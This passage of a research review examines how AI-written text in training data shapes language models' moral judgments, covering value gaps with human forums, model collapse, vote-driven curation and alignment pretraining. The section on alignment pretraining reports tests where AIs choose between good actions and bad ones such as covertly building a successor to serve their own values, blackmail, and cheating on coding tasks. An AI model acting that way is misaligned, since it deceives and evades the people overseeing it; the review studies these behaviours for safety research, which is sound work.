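People and models also differ greatly in the reasons they give. In *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, Russo, Röttger and colleagues (2025) compared ten models with the forum on 1,618 dilemmas from the second half of 2024. They asked each model for as many verdicts as people had given, to compare the whole spread of opinion.

The models' verdicts were close to the human split when nearly everyone agreed. The gap grew as people disagreed more, and on the most divided posts the GPT models were off by about 34 percentage points. They usually settled on one answer, most often that the conduct was acceptable. Pooling different models narrowed the gap only slightly, which suggests that they err in the same direction.

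Russo and colleagues then sorted the reasons into 60 moral values. The ten most common values made up 81.6% of all mentions in the AI answers and 35.2% in the human ones. Autonomy alone accounted for 22.3% of AI mentions and 5.5% of human ones. Values such as inclusion, convenience and the welfare of children came up more often in the human answers.

Some of this contrast may come from how software sorted the responses by the values they expressed. Chatbots tend to name their values outright, but the software has to infer the values behind a comment like "dude, she's your mom." The models were also given versions of the posts that GPT-4o mini had paraphrased, while people had judged the originals. These effects would have to be very large to produce a 46-point difference, though.

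Post-training offers a plausible explanation. In preference data for advice questions, Cheng and colleagues found that 38% of the preferred answers validated the user's feelings, compared with 33% of the rejected ones. That is a small gap, but training can magnify it. In the standard form of preference optimization, the ideal trained model gives an answer y to a prompt x the probability

π(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x) · exp(β · r(x, y)),

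where π₀ is the model before this training, r is the reward that the answer earns, and β sets how hard the training pushes. Suppose the original model sides with the poster 60% of the time, so that the odds are 1.5 to 1. If siding with the poster earns a little more reward, and β times that advantage is 3, the odds are multiplied by about 20 and the share rises to 97%.

In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) saw this kind of collapse in experiments. They trained three models on everyday choices between competing values, such as personal independence and loyalty to a group, and always rewarded the same side. The models soon chose that side on nearly every new question, including those about work and family, which the training had left out. With more training, they also became worse at arguing the other side on request. Commercial developers don't train on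 such lopsided data, so the experiments show that one-sided rewards can cause the collapse, but not how large the effect is in a real assistant.

### Who wrote the test posts?

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva chose posts from early 2025 so that the models were less likely to have seen them in training, but by then AI was writing some of the posts. If it wrote a tenth of them, about 290 of the 2,939 dilemmas came from a chatbot. The researchers kept Gemini off their panel of judges because it had written the altered versions, and models may favor their own prose. The same worry applies when GPT-4.1 judges a post that someone wrote with ChatGPT, but nobody could identify those posts to remove them.

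Some of the late-2024 posts that Russo and colleagues used may also be AI-written, and Ayad and Mitra deliberately used AI-written questions. Researchers can avoid some AI text by using older collections, as Cheng and colleagues did, but a model may have memorized those posts and what the forum said about them.

If chatbots tend to write dilemmas with clear answers, AI-written test posts probably make the models look a little more like people than they are. Nobody has checked whether chatbots do tend to write such dilemmas.

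### What mixing does to the average

The formula for mixing honest and invented stories applies to verdicts too. If h is the share of human verdicts that blame the poster, a the share of AI verdicts that do, and s the synthetic share (here the fraction of verdicts that AI wrote), the overall rate is

(1 − s)h + s · a.

Botzer and colleagues' counts give an h of 36%, including replies that blame everyone. A pessimistic assumption for a is 18%, half the human rate. That is slightly below the 20% implied for GPT-4o and far below the 36% for the average model, though models might blame even less on forums without labels.

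If AI writes 2% of the verdicts, about the most that Pangram's scan suggests for longer replies, the overall rate is 0.98 × 36% + 0.02 × 18% = 35.6%. If AI wrote 13% of them, as it does of long Reddit texts, the rate would be 33.7%. If all of that 13% came from Gemini 1.5 Flash, whose verdicts are more severe, with a 60% rate, the overall rate would still reach only 39.1%. The shift is always AI's share of the verdicts times the difference between the AI and human rates, so a small share can't move the overall rate far.

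The formula can also help test explanations for changes in the blame rate. In late 2024, Russo and colleagues counted 63% of replies as "not at fault" and 27% as "at fault". Among replies with one of those two labels, the blame rate was 30%, down from 34% in older data from Botzer and colleagues. The drop is more likely due to differences in how the two teams selected posts than to lenient chatbots. With a chatbot blame rate (a) of 18%, chatbots would have had to write about a quarter of all the verdicts to cause the drop, which is far above any estimate.

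The link between what people did and how others judged it can weaken even when the overall blame rate stays the same. At a synthetic share of 13%, verdicts with the eight models' average blame rate of 36% would leave the overall rate unchanged. But conduct that every person condemns would draw blame in 94% of verdicts, and conduct that no person condemns would draw it in 3%. Less common reasons would also make up a smaller share of those given. The 50 values outside the ten that the models mention most account for about 65% of mentions in human replies, and this would fall to about 59% if human and AI replies mentioned equally many values.

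### How rare situations get crowded out

These are modest losses, and they assume that AI text is spread evenly over every kind of situation. It almost certainly isn't. If a fraction p of human stories and a fraction q of AI stories concern some particular situation, the synthetic share within that situation is

s · q / ((1 − s)p + s · q).

Suppose, using invented figures, that a collection holds 100,000 stories, 13,000 of them AI-written. It includes 100 stories about weddings in a small religious community whose members think it rude to bring a gift. Humans wrote 40 of these, and the gift causes offence in 36. Chatbots wrote the other 60, mostly following the majority custom, and the gift causes offence in only 12. Across all 100, 48% treat the gift as a mistake, compared with 90% of the human ones, and a model trained on the collection could reasonably infer that the community has no settled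 view. The average over all 100,000 stories would barely change.

This can hardly happen for common situations, because thousands of human stories about late guests would outweigh the AI ones. It is possible only for subjects that people have written little about and chatbots have covered comparatively often. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) gives some reason to think that such subjects exist. It examined more than five million pages and estimated that nearly 25% contained AI text by August 2026, well above the 10% that Pew's researchers found in July with a different sample and method. AI text was least common on the most central pages of the web, and most common and growing fastest on the least central ones. The few pages about a little-known custom are more likely to be among the least central.

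A rare custom can also become rarer simply because chatbots never write about it. Its share of the collection would then fall by 13%, from ten stories in 100,000 to fewer than nine. One such loss would be hard to notice, but the losses could add up if later models also left the custom out. In a single round of training, the more serious risk is that chatbots write many confident stories that get a custom wrong.

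## What happens when models train on the text of earlier models

If chatbots leave a custom out of their stories, it becomes slightly rarer in the text that later models learn from. Those models may then write about it even less. Researchers call it recursive training when each generation of models learns partly from text that earlier generations wrote.

### Why rare cases go first

Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues gave the best-known account of the problem in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024). In the simplest version, the first model trains on human text and writes a new collection of the same size. Each later model trains only on the previous model's collection and writes another for the next.

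Even a model that reproduced every frequency in its training text perfectly would lose something, because each new collection is a finite sample. Suppose a collection holds 10,000 stories and one of them mentions a certain custom. Each new story then has a 1 in 10,000 chance of mentioning it, and the chance that none of the next 10,000 does is

(1 − 1/10,000)^10,000 ≈ 37%.

If that happens, the custom is gone for good, since no later model ever sees it.

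The custom could also, by chance, turn up in three stories instead of one. Its expected share stays the same from one generation to the next, but if it drops to zero, it can't come back. If the process ran forever, only one version of each norm would survive, and each version's chance of surviving would equal its original share. A version that 30% of the stories followed at the start would have a 30% chance of ending up as the only one.

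Anything common would take a very long time to disappear this way. According to *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (2024), the time it takes to forget a word is roughly proportional to how often the word occurred in the original text. By the same rule, a custom that appears in a thousand stories should last about a hundred times as long as one that appears in ten. Chance alone therefore threatens customs that people have barely written about, but it poses little threat to common norms such as the one against being late.

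Real models can also lose rare cases because they are too simple to represent all the patterns in their training text, or because the training procedure fails to find the best fit. Shumailov and colleagues' experiment included all of these errors. They fine-tuned a small, 125-million-parameter model from Meta on Wikipedia articles. It then wrote a continuation of every passage, and the next generation trained on the continuations. Perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts real text, rose from about 20 to 28. By the ninth generation, a prompt about medieval church towers produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. When each generation also trained on a random 10% of the original articles, performance fell only slightly.

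This was a harsh test because the software searched for highly probable continuations, which removes unusual text faster than random sampling does. The version without original articles also discarded all earlier text, which Schaeffer and colleagues consider unrealistic.

### Keeping the old text

In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) trained language models of 9 to 125 million parameters on TinyStories, a collection of very simple children's stories. Each model wrote a new collection of the same size, which either replaced the old text or was added to it before the next model was trained. Later models became steadily worse at predicting the original kind of story when the new text replaced the old, but stayed as good or improved slightly when it was added.

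A simpler statistical model helps explain the result. If every generation's data are kept, the i-th generation supplies only 1/i of the total, and its random errors add to the squared error in proportion to 1/i². The sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … never exceeds π²/6, so the squared error stays below about 1.64 times that of the first model. If each generation's data replace the earlier data, every generation adds its full error, and after ten generations the squared error is ten times that of the first model.

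GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the TinyStories collection, so the language experiment shows that keeping old text protects later models even when a model wrote that text. But the experiment measured average performance. In a separate experiment with pictures of faces, Gerstgrasser and colleagues found that accumulating data preserved the main differences between faces, such as gender, while details such as glasses and accessories seemed to disappear. A story model with the same problem would still write about all sorts of weddings, but no longer about those where giving a gift is rude.

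*When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* (2026) cites an argument that model collapse could affect less widely used languages and marginalized communities earlier and more severely, because training data cover them thinly.

Keeping old text also helps less if developers can't afford to train on all of it. Suppose each generation adds as much AI-written text as there was human text at the start. After nine generations, only a tenth of the pool is human-written. A developer who trains on the whole pool still uses every human story, but one whose budget covers only a tenth of the pool gets about a tenth of the human stories. A custom that appears in ten human stories would then appear in about one of the stories used for training.

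Kazdan, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) tested this case in *Collapse or Thrive?* by training each generation on a fixed-size sample from a growing pool. In five kinds of task, including language-model training, performance declined faster than when models trained on the whole pool, but much more slowly than when new data replaced the old, and the decline usually levelled off. Real developers probably fall between using a fixed-size sample and using the whole pool, because their training budgets have grown too. Meta trained the first version of Llama on 1.4 trillion tokens and the third on 15 trillion.

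Even a developer who keeps everything can lose variety in thinly covered subjects. For data that follow a single bell curve, Kazdan and colleagues proved that the expected variance settles at a fraction

sin(π/√n) / (π/√n)

of its original value, where n is the number of examples in each generation. With 1,000 examples, the loss is about 0.2%. With 100 it is 1.6%, and with ten it is 16%. Stories are much more complicated than a bell curve, but there is no obvious reason why small samples would be safer for them.

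The amount of human text also affects whether AI text is useful. Kazdan and colleagues found that a little AI text could improve a model when human data were scarce, but any amount made it worse when human data were plentiful. In *How to Synthesize Text Data without Model Collapse?*, Zhu, Cheng and colleagues found that models trained on mixtures with larger synthetic shares tended to perform worse. AI-written stories could still help a model learn about a custom that few people have described, if the stories describe it accurately.

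Theorists broadly agree that the supply of human text matters. *Self-Verification Provably Prevents Model Collapse in Recursive Synthetic Training* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) shows that errors grow exponentially without enough real data. *A Theoretical Perspective* (Fu, 2025) finds that training converges if a constant proportion of the data is real. Together with the experiments, these results are good evidence for view two's claim that old human text prevents a general collapse, but much weaker evidence that it protects rare customs.

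### Twenty generations of posts

*Recursive Training Loops in LLMs* (Kovač, Perez and colleagues, 2025) describes the experiment that most closely resembles an online forum. The researchers used two collections of human text from Twitter, two from Reddit and one from Wikipedia. They trained a small model on 8,000 human texts, had it write new ones, and pooled these with fresh human texts in a chosen proportion. For each later generation, they took an unmodified base model, one of four with one to two billion parameters, and trained it on 4,000 texts from the pool. They ran each chain for 20 generations and repeated it five times.

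The study measured variety by comparing the meanings of 250 generated texts, and had a larger model score quality from 0 to 100. On general tweets, quality and variety almost didn't change when AI wrote 1/16 of the new text, fell somewhat at 1/8, and fell more at 1/4. From 1/2 upward, the losses were all about the same size.

That pattern came from one collection. Quality and variety also fell with one of the Reddit collections, but they fell little with the other, which consisted of posts from 50 high-quality forums, or with a collection of tweets by US senators. With Wikipedia text, the losses were largest at intermediate shares of AI text. Kovač and colleagues suspect that models learn more readily from AI text because it resembles what they would write anyway. In a half-and-half mixture, a model would then learn mostly from the AI half, and so from only half as much text. A simple simulation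 with this assumption produced the same pattern.

AI writes about 13% of long texts on Reddit, close to 1/8. At that share, the general tweets changed noticeably, but the highest-quality ones did not until the share reached 1/4. It is therefore hard to say whether an advice forum would behave more like the general tweets or the highest-quality ones.

To find out why collections differ, Kovač and colleagues divided four of them into 800 groups of similar texts and ran two chains on each group. Losses tended to be larger in groups with more varied wording and smaller in groups with higher-quality text. Groups with a wider range of meanings tended to lose less quality, while groups with longer texts tended to lose more. Length was the strongest predictor in the combined analysis. That is a bad sign for personal stories, especially since the experiment left out texts longer than 200 tokens and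 the average post on r/AmItheAsshole is 381 words long.

Another experiment trained models on Reddit, Twitter and Wikipedia text together, then asked them for each kind separately. The researchers tested whether six properties of each site's human text predicted two kinds of loss on that site and on the other two. They found 18 significant effects in 36 tests within a single site, but only three in 72 tests between sites, where chance alone would produce three or four at the usual 5% threshold.

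The many AI posts on LinkedIn might therefore have little effect on how a model writes a Reddit post. But the same result also means that good human text elsewhere may not make up for poor text on Reddit. It's also unclear which site's text matters most when a user asks an assistant for advice, since the assistant isn't imitating a post on any particular site.

Of the study's measures, political lean was the closest to a norm. The team made five collections of tweets by left-wing and right-wing senators, each with a different proportion of the two, and a model rated the generated tweets from 0 (far left) to 100 (far right). Over 20 generations, the strongly left-wing and strongly right-wing collections became more moderate. The moderately left-wing ones moved further left, while the moderately right-wing ones crossed the centre and ended on the left. Neutral tweets seemed to replace the extreme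 ones, and the proportions of milder partisan tweets stayed about the same.

All of these movements would make sense if the models drifted toward a single point slightly left of centre. A collection on either side would move toward that point, and its bias would appear to shrink, grow or reverse depending on where it started. The point might not really be left of centre, though, because a language model was used to set the centre.

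Kovač and colleagues didn't measure moral verdicts. A similar experiment could start with r/AmItheAsshole threads from before ChatGPT, have each generation of models write new stories and verdicts, and test every generation on the same set of old human stories. Researchers could then track the overall blame rate and the verdicts on rare customs. The experiment would need to cover several forums, because the political results depended so much on the starting text.

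### How a small bias adds up

Campedelli sets out the general worry in a short mathematical model. At each step, the training data are a mixture of human text, in proportion α, and text from the latest model, in proportion 1 − α. The next model trains on that mixture and then writes the AI text for the next mixture. Campedelli assumes that α falls over time and hypothesises that this increases the distance between the models' behaviour and human behaviour. The equations express this hypothesis but do not prove it, and the model includes no numerical estimates.

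A simpler version with a constant human share shows what sort of numbers to expect. Let h be the rate of "not at fault" verdicts among people, and let xₜ be the rate in the training data of generation t. Suppose that every model says "not at fault" slightly more often than its training data do, by a fixed bias b. The next generation's rate is then

xₜ₊₁ = αh + (1 − α)(xₜ + b),

and over time the rate settles at

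h + b(1 − α)/α.

A single round of mixing human and AI text shifts the rate by b(1 − α), where α is the human share, and repeated training multiplies that shift by 1/α. The multiplier is 1.15 when the human share is 87%, roughly the figure for long Reddit texts, and 10 when it is 10%.

A constant bias becomes unrealistic when the shift is large, because if each model added two points, the models would eventually excuse everyone. The senators' tweets suggest a different rule, in which each model moves part of the way toward a resting point. In the last column of the table, people say "not at fault" 64% of the time, as they did in Botzer and colleagues' data. Each model moves a tenth of the way from the rate in its training text toward an invented resting point of 84%, so the first model adds two points, as it does under the constant bias.

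| Human share (α) | Final shift with a constant bias of 2 points | Final shift with a resting point |
|---|---|---|
| 0.87 | 0.3 points | 0.3 points |
| 0.5 | 2 points | 1.8 points |
| 0.1 | 18 points | 9.5 points |

These are shifts in the training data. With a constant bias, the models' own verdicts would be another two points higher.

The two rules agree closely as long as people write at least half the text. The shift also takes much longer when people write less of it. Almost the whole shift happens in the first generation when the human share is 87%, but at 10% it takes about seven generations to get halfway to the 18 points.

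The calculation depends on three other assumptions. The first is that all the AI text comes from the latest model, although real collections also contain text from earlier, less biased models. The second is that every model is biased in the same direction. The third is that human verdicts stay fixed, although they would change if people began to adopt the models' opinions. The calculation does not address whether a model's own bias survives the later stages of training.

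The human share also varies by subject. In the invented example about a small religious community, chatbots wrote 60 of the 100 stories about its weddings, so the multiplier there is 2.5. The bias might also be far larger than two points, because the models have little information about the custom.

### How votes choose the survivors

The calculation so far assumes that all AI text has an equal chance of reaching the next model. In practice, someone asks a chatbot for several drafts and posts the best one. Readers then vote on the posted stories, and narrators retell the popular ones. A story selected at each step may end up in the training data several times, while the rejected drafts never appear.

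Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, worked out what this kind of selection does. In their model, people see K outputs and usually pick one that they like, and the next model trains on the winners. If r(x) is how much people like output x, and K is very large, the probability of x after t rounds is

pₜ(x) ∝ p₀(x) · exp(t · r(x)).

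This has the same form as the formula for preference optimization, with the number of rounds setting the strength of the training. Ordinary readers would be doing a kind of preference training without knowing it, and each round would strengthen its effect. If nothing else enters the training data, only the best-liked kind of output survives.

Even a mild preference for one kind of story can make it common after several generations of models. Suppose that 10% of a model's stories feature an outrageous bride. People see two drafts at a time, and they choose a story with such a bride over a calmer one two times out of three. If each new model learns only from the chosen drafts, the share of stories with such a bride rises to 34% after five generations and 73% after ten.

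Human stories limit this very effectively, up to a point. If people keep contributing stories of which 10% feature an outrageous bride, the final share is 10.5% when AI writes 13% of the text, 14% when it writes half, and 71% when it writes 90%. For this preference, the tipping point is an AI share of 75%, above which outrageous brides would remain common in the training data even if people almost stopped writing about them.

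Ferbach and colleagues tested their theory on small pictures of ten kinds of object, such as airplanes, using software in place of human judges. When the software selected for airplanes, the models produced almost nothing else after ten rounds. When it selected for any picture it could classify confidently, some kinds still became much more common than others, apparently because they were easier to classify. This second result is more relevant to forums, because readers who simply vote for well-told stories could change which situations appear if some situations are easier to turn into a good story. When the training data included a substantial share of real pictures, the mix of objects stayed roughly even.

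Dishonest voting may be harder to counter. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025) repeated the picture experiment with an attacker who manipulated the choices, and a limited amount of real data didn't prevent the damage. People who buy Reddit accounts to promote products could have a similar effect if they controlled enough votes, though neither study tested text or real forum votes.

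Readers' votes can favor different stories from the ones models tend to write. By default, GPT-4o mini writes about peaceful festivals in small towns, while forum readers reward conflict and certainty. Selection by votes could therefore make AI-written stories less bland, but not necessarily more accurate.

### When one model writes most of the text

A few companies' chatbots probably write most of the AI text online. If one of them dominates, later models might gradually start to write like it. Liu and Han tested this in September 2026 with eight open models of one to three billion parameters (*A Dominant Supplier Slows Recursive Drift More Than It Steers It*).

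In each generation, all eight models wrote short texts, and the researchers combined 2,100 of them into a pool. They then reset every model to its original state and trained it on the whole pool. In the basic version, each model supplied an equal share. In other versions, Microsoft's Phi-2 supplied 28%, 50% or 90%. Liu and Han chose Phi-2 because its writing was the least like the others', so any shift toward its writing would be easy to see.

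After five generations, the other models were no closer to Phi-2's writing than when all the models contributed equally, whatever Phi-2's share of the pool was. All eight models drifted in much the same direction, and Phi-2 mainly slowed the others down. When it wrote 90% of the pool, they finished about two and a half generations behind, because Phi-2 changed little in that run and kept filling the pool with text like that of an earlier generation. At 50%, it slowed them by about one generation. A model from Alibaba's Qwen family, given the same 50% share, didn't slow the others at all.

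The shared direction came mainly from a repetition penalty, a setting that made each model less likely to reuse a word. The words people repeat most are ones like "the" and "of". Over five generations of equal shares, the 20 most common of these fell from 211 to 78 per thousand words. When Liu and Han removed the penalty, the same words became more common instead, and the models began to repeat themselves.

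Human text also reduced the drift. The models drifted 20% less when human text replaced a quarter of a pool in which Phi-2 had the largest share, and 42% less when it replaced half. In both cases they still drifted in the same direction. Each result comes from one run.

The experiment may understate how much a dominant model can influence the others. Every generation started again from models that had not been trained on the pool, so influence couldn't build up in the models themselves. Liu and Han point out that the models did converge in *What happens when generative AI models train recursively on each others' outputs?* (2025), where each model continued training from its previous state for fifteen generations. Neither study tests what happens when a developer pretrains a new model on recent web text, where AI text would be present from the start.

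Liu and Han measured style, and a shared habit of dropping "the" does not harm how people treat each other. But chatbots from different companies also seem to share habits of judgment, as Russo and colleagues' pooled verdicts suggested. If norms drift as style did in this experiment, dividing the market more evenly among AI companies would do little to change the direction of the drift.

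## Whether stories in the training text change how a model behaves

A model can learn from its training text that passengers quarrel over seats without becoming quarrelsome. Changes to that text matter for an assistant's conduct only if their effects last through post-training. Most experiments on this use stories about AI systems, because researchers can generate them in bulk and then ask a model what it would do in the AI's position.

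### Good and bad examples of AI conduct

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained four models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch and varied only the material about AI. Each model trained on about 500 billion tokens of web text, followed by 50 billion tokens of midtraining. One model trained on ordinary text. For another, the researchers removed most documents that discuss AI. The remaining two trained on ordinary text plus synthetic documents, about 1% of the total, in which an AI faces a high-stakes choice. The AI behaves well in the documents for one of these models and badly in those for the other. The documents imitate news articles, textbook chapters, research papers, science fiction and film summaries, and they explain why the AI didn't take the other option.

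The test consisted of 4,174 questions, each with two possible actions. In one question, an AI is designing its successor and can either make it follow the developers' specification or secretly make it serve the AI's own values. For 2,671 of the questions, the researchers had generated documents about similar scenarios, roughly 2,800 of each kind per question. The other 1,503 questions had no matching documents. The table shows how often each model chose the bad action before any post-training.

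| Training text | Questions with matching documents | Questions without |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Bad examples added | 51% | 40% |
| Good examples added | 9% | 6% |

The good examples worked about as well on questions without matching documents, so the model had learned something more general than the answers to particular dilemmas. The bad examples had a small effect on the matching questions and none on the others. Ordinary web text probably explains part of this weak effect. Removing the text about AI lowered the rate of bad choices from 45% to 31%, so models were already learning from the web to expect bad conduct from AIs, and another 1% of similar text added little. If everyday norms work the same way, AI-written stories will have the least effect on subjects that people have written about thoroughly, and more on customs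 they have barely described.

All four models then went through the same post-training, with 2.15 million example conversations and 270,000 preference pairs. When instructed to be helpful, harmless and honest, the model with good examples chose the bad action 9% of the time, against 34% for the model with ordinary text, so the benefit of good examples lasted. The model with bad examples no longer did worse than the one with ordinary text. It chose the bad action *less* often, though still more often than the model with good examples. Tice and colleagues suggest that a model may be easier to train out of bad conduct if it has seen plenty of it.

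Timing also mattered. In further runs, the researchers added the synthetic documents only in the last 1% of training before post-training, using about a tenth as many. After post-training, models given the good examples late made bad choices 15.2% of the time, compared with 13.2% for models given them throughout. Late bad examples could also leave a model worse off after post-training, unlike bad examples spread throughout pretraining. If a developer ends pretraining with recent web text to bring a model up to date, AI-written stories in that text may therefore have more influence than their share of the whole collection suggests.

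Each model came from a single training run, so the small differences could be chance, though a gap of 25 points is unlikely to be. The test is the more serious limitation, because a model that picks the better of two written options may still behave differently in a long conversation.

### More realistic tests

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, from March 2026, used the same synthetic documents on a model about the size of o4-mini, one of the company's smaller reasoning models. One version trained on 230,000 documents with good examples, another on 230,000 with bad examples, and a third on none. All three then went through post-training on mathematics, coding and reasoning problems. The researchers left out safety training so that it wouldn't hide the effect of the documents.

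On the two-option questions, the versions ranked in the expected order, with smaller gaps than in the original study. In chat tests, the versions trained on good and bad examples mostly behaved similarly, and both did at least as well as the version with no extra documents. The version with bad examples did better than the one with good examples on difficult trade-offs involving human well-being, but worse on a blackmail test. The researchers also gave the models agent tasks, including coding problems they could pass only by cheating. Average scores on the agent tasks did not differ significantly between versions.

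OpenAI tentatively suggests that either kind of document makes misconduct by AIs a more prominent subject for the model, which helps it learn good behaviour later. If so, a story does more to make misconduct prominent than to make the model favour or oppose it. The company also says that 340 million tokens may have been too few.

Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic got a more lasting effect. Training on documents about Claude's constitution, together with fictional stories about well-behaved AIs, cut the rate of blackmail in a test from 65% to 19%. In separate runs with a smaller Claude model, the benefit of the constitution documents lasted through reinforcement learning, a form of post-training that rewards a model's own answers. But that reinforcement learning rewarded harmless behaviour, whereas OpenAI's rewarded correct solutions to problems. Anthropic's documents also described a whole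 character and its reasons, while OpenAI used accounts of single decisions. Either difference could explain the conflicting results, and nobody has tested them separately.

The same work shows that a model may learn little from examples of good conduct alone. The researchers first trained a model on about 10,000 transcripts in which an AI declined temptations very similar to those in the test, and misconduct fell only from 22% to 15%. When the AI in the transcripts also reasoned about its ethical obligations, the rate fell to about 3%. The advice dataset, in which a model helps invented users with their dilemmas, contained only 3 million tokens but achieved the same improvement as an 85-million-token set of temptations. The material most like an advice forum was therefore the most efficient, even though in the test the AI faced the dilemma itself and had tools to act with.

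Background documents can also change what a model learns from later examples. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of a Llama model on documents that explained the same taste in cheese differently, as a liking for affordable things or for American things. Both copies then trained on identical conversations expressing preferences such as cream cheese over Brie. Afterward, the first copy preferred cheaper art and transport, and the second endorsed more pro-American political positions. The documents had weaker effects without the cheese conversations. In another test, combining background documents with example conversations reduced misconduct from 68% to 5% in one Qwen model and from 54% to 7% in another.

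This matters for everyday norms because developers' examples can cover only a few of them. Suppose post-training includes conversations in which the assistant advises someone not to criticize a host's cooking. The advice fits both a norm of gratitude toward hosts and a norm of avoiding conflict. A model that has trained on thousands of stories in which everyone reconciles might adopt the second norm and discourage a user from complaining about a landlord. Post-training would have produced the intended advice about hosts, but the earlier stories would have influenced how the model generalized from it. No experiment has tested this with manners.

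### Compassion for animals

*Alignment midtraining for animals* (Brazilek and Tidmarsh, 2026) describes an attempt to instil concern for animals, a value that most developers don't train for. The main dataset was about 2,700 AI-written documents, such as institutional reports, in which this concern goes together with good results. The documents contain no instruction to care about animals. A small Llama model trained on them scored 77% on a test of compassionate reasoning, compared with 40% for one trained on questions and answers with similar content.

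The comparison between documents and examples isn't fair, because the model trained on animal-welfare documents learned from about 27 times as many relevant tokens. That model also showed more compassion toward people, whom its documents never mentioned, than a model trained on documents about urban density. This difference remained after further training on ordinary instructions.

The 37-point lead of documents over questions and answers lasted less well. After 2,500 ordinary instruction examples, the model trained on documents scored 47.9% and the one trained on questions and answers scored 41.7%. After 5,000 examples, which is very little post-training by commercial standards, they scored 52.2% and 51.7%, so the lead had almost disappeared. The documents may still have had some effect, since both models had been taught compassion in one way or the other.

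The subject of the later training also matters. In *Helpfulness Hurts*, Seawell, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) took a model trained on compassion documents and fine-tuned it on either general helpfulness or coding data. Its compassion score was 35.7% after the helpfulness data and 65.2% after the coding data. This may be because helpfulness data include many conversations about ordinary life, where the two kinds of training compete, while coding data have little effect on that part of the model's behaviour. If so, an assistant's post-training would override forum stories on the subjects it covers, such as breakups and job interviews, but the stories would keep more of their influence on subjects it doesn't cover, such as the etiquette of a small religious community.

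The scores also varied with the chatbot that wrote the documents. Brazilek and Tidmarsh used identical templates with three chatbots, and the resulting scores were 46.7% for text by Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, 38.4% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 37.3% for Grok-4-Fast. They ran each version only once, so the ranking may not hold if the experiment is repeated, but the differences are a reason not to treat all AI-written text as interchangeable.

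### If a model can tell that a story is invented

Some alignment researchers object that this kind of training could stop working, or backfire, as models become more capable. Synthetic documents describe events that appear nowhere else in the training text, and models are good at recognizing who or what wrote a passage. A capable model might therefore store these documents separately from its knowledge of the real world. It might also conclude that its developers had tried to deceive it, and take on the character of someone who distrusts them.

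Defenders reply that a model in pretraining has no settled character that could feel deceived. The documents only need to give post-training a good starting point, and they can do that before the model knows much about its own situation. Developers already use synthetic text for many purposes, so a model that later worked out how it was trained would have no special reason to resent these documents. Developers could also label the documents as invented.

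Some evidence suggests that labels of this kind make little difference. According to *Story Imprinting* (2026), Slocum and colleagues found in 2025 that the credibility of the people making a claim in synthetic documents hardly affected whether a model came to believe it. But their training sets were far smaller than the 11 billion tokens that Tice and colleagues generated, and a claim that contradicts basic facts may be easier for a model to disregard.

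The objection is weaker for forum stories in one respect, because a model has little to go on in identifying them as false. An invented quarrel over an airplane seat contradicts nothing and sits among thousands of similar posts. Recognizing it as false might not help much either, since the stories in Anthropic's experiments were openly fictional and still changed how models behaved. But the objection is stronger in another respect, because a model that could reliably recognize AI-written posts might learn to treat them as a separate genre, much as models in the experiments on repeated training kept Reddit and Wikipedia apart. The invented stories would then not distort what it learns about how people behave.

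### What supervised fine-tuning and preference data change

Models seem to learn a good deal about morality during pretraining. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) compared seven base models with their post-trained versions. The base models had distinct internal patterns for five broad kinds of moral concern, such as fairness and loyalty, and post-training rearranged these patterns without creating them. The study used ordinary social norms as a neutral baseline, so it can't show whether the same is true of manners.

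Post-training can also push models in different directions on the same question. *Whose Norms?* (2026) tested whether models favour a culture's norms or a person's own preferences when the two conflict. Post-training moved Llama models toward personal preference but moved DeepSeek and Mistral models toward cultural norms. A developer's choices at this stage can evidently outweigh some of what models share from pretraining on similar web text.

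Bhatia and colleagues' study of value drift shows how early in post-training this can happen. They asked models the same 550 questions at intervals during training. A small Llama model became 38 percentage points more neutral on immigration when it trained on people's conversations with GPT-3.5, and nearly all of the change came in the first 9% of training steps. In that dataset, 72% of the answers about immigration were neutral. In Alpaca, a set of AI-written instructions and answers, 67% were supportive, and models trained on it became more supportive. Neither dataset's makers set out to teach opinions on immigration.

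Preference optimization changed little after that, probably because it shifts the odds between two answers only as far as their rewards differ. In standard preference data, the chosen and rejected answers usually take the same stance and differ in length, tone or style. The two stances then get about the same average reward, so the odds between them hardly change.

To test this explanation, Bhatia and colleagues created pairs of answers, one supporting a position and the other opposing it. When fine-tuning had already made supportive answers likely, a common method, direct preference optimization, raised support on immigration by 53 points. When the opposing answers were preferred instead, the same method moved the model only partway toward opposition. Another method, which penalizes a model for moving away from its fine-tuned version, changed almost nothing in either case. So preference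 data can change a model's norms if the chosen and rejected answers consistently differ on them. Validating the user's feelings may be one such norm, since Cheng and colleagues found it somewhat more often in the preferred answers.

Fine-tuning can also exaggerate whichever opinion is more common in its data. For *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) took survey questions on which two groups of Americans, such as Democrats and Republicans, gave different majority answers. They built eleven training sets in which the share of one group's answers ran from 0% to 100%, then trained three models in five ways. On reworded versions of the training questions, models trained in all five ways favored the more common opinion more strongly than their data did. On questions that the training didn't cover, models still moved toward the more common opinion,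 but less strongly.

The exaggeration remained when Liu and colleagues measured the probabilities of all the answers. It therefore doesn't arise only because models usually give the likeliest answer, which turns a 70% majority into a near certainty. It also persisted when the researchers added general task data to the opinions, which is closer to how developers train models. It was much weaker when the models reasoned before answering.

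Removing a preference was harder than creating one. A second round of supervised fine-tuning on roughly balanced data brought every model back to the middle, but direct preference optimization needed a clear majority of opposing opinions to undo a strong preference. Some combinations that included reinforcement learning couldn't undo it with any mixture of opinions. If post-training data on wedding disputes sided with the person paying in 70% of cases, a model could therefore side with them far more often than that, and adding balanced disputes later might not correct it. This would fit Russo and colleagues' finding that models settle on one answer where people are divided, although survey questions about politics are very different from wedding disputes.

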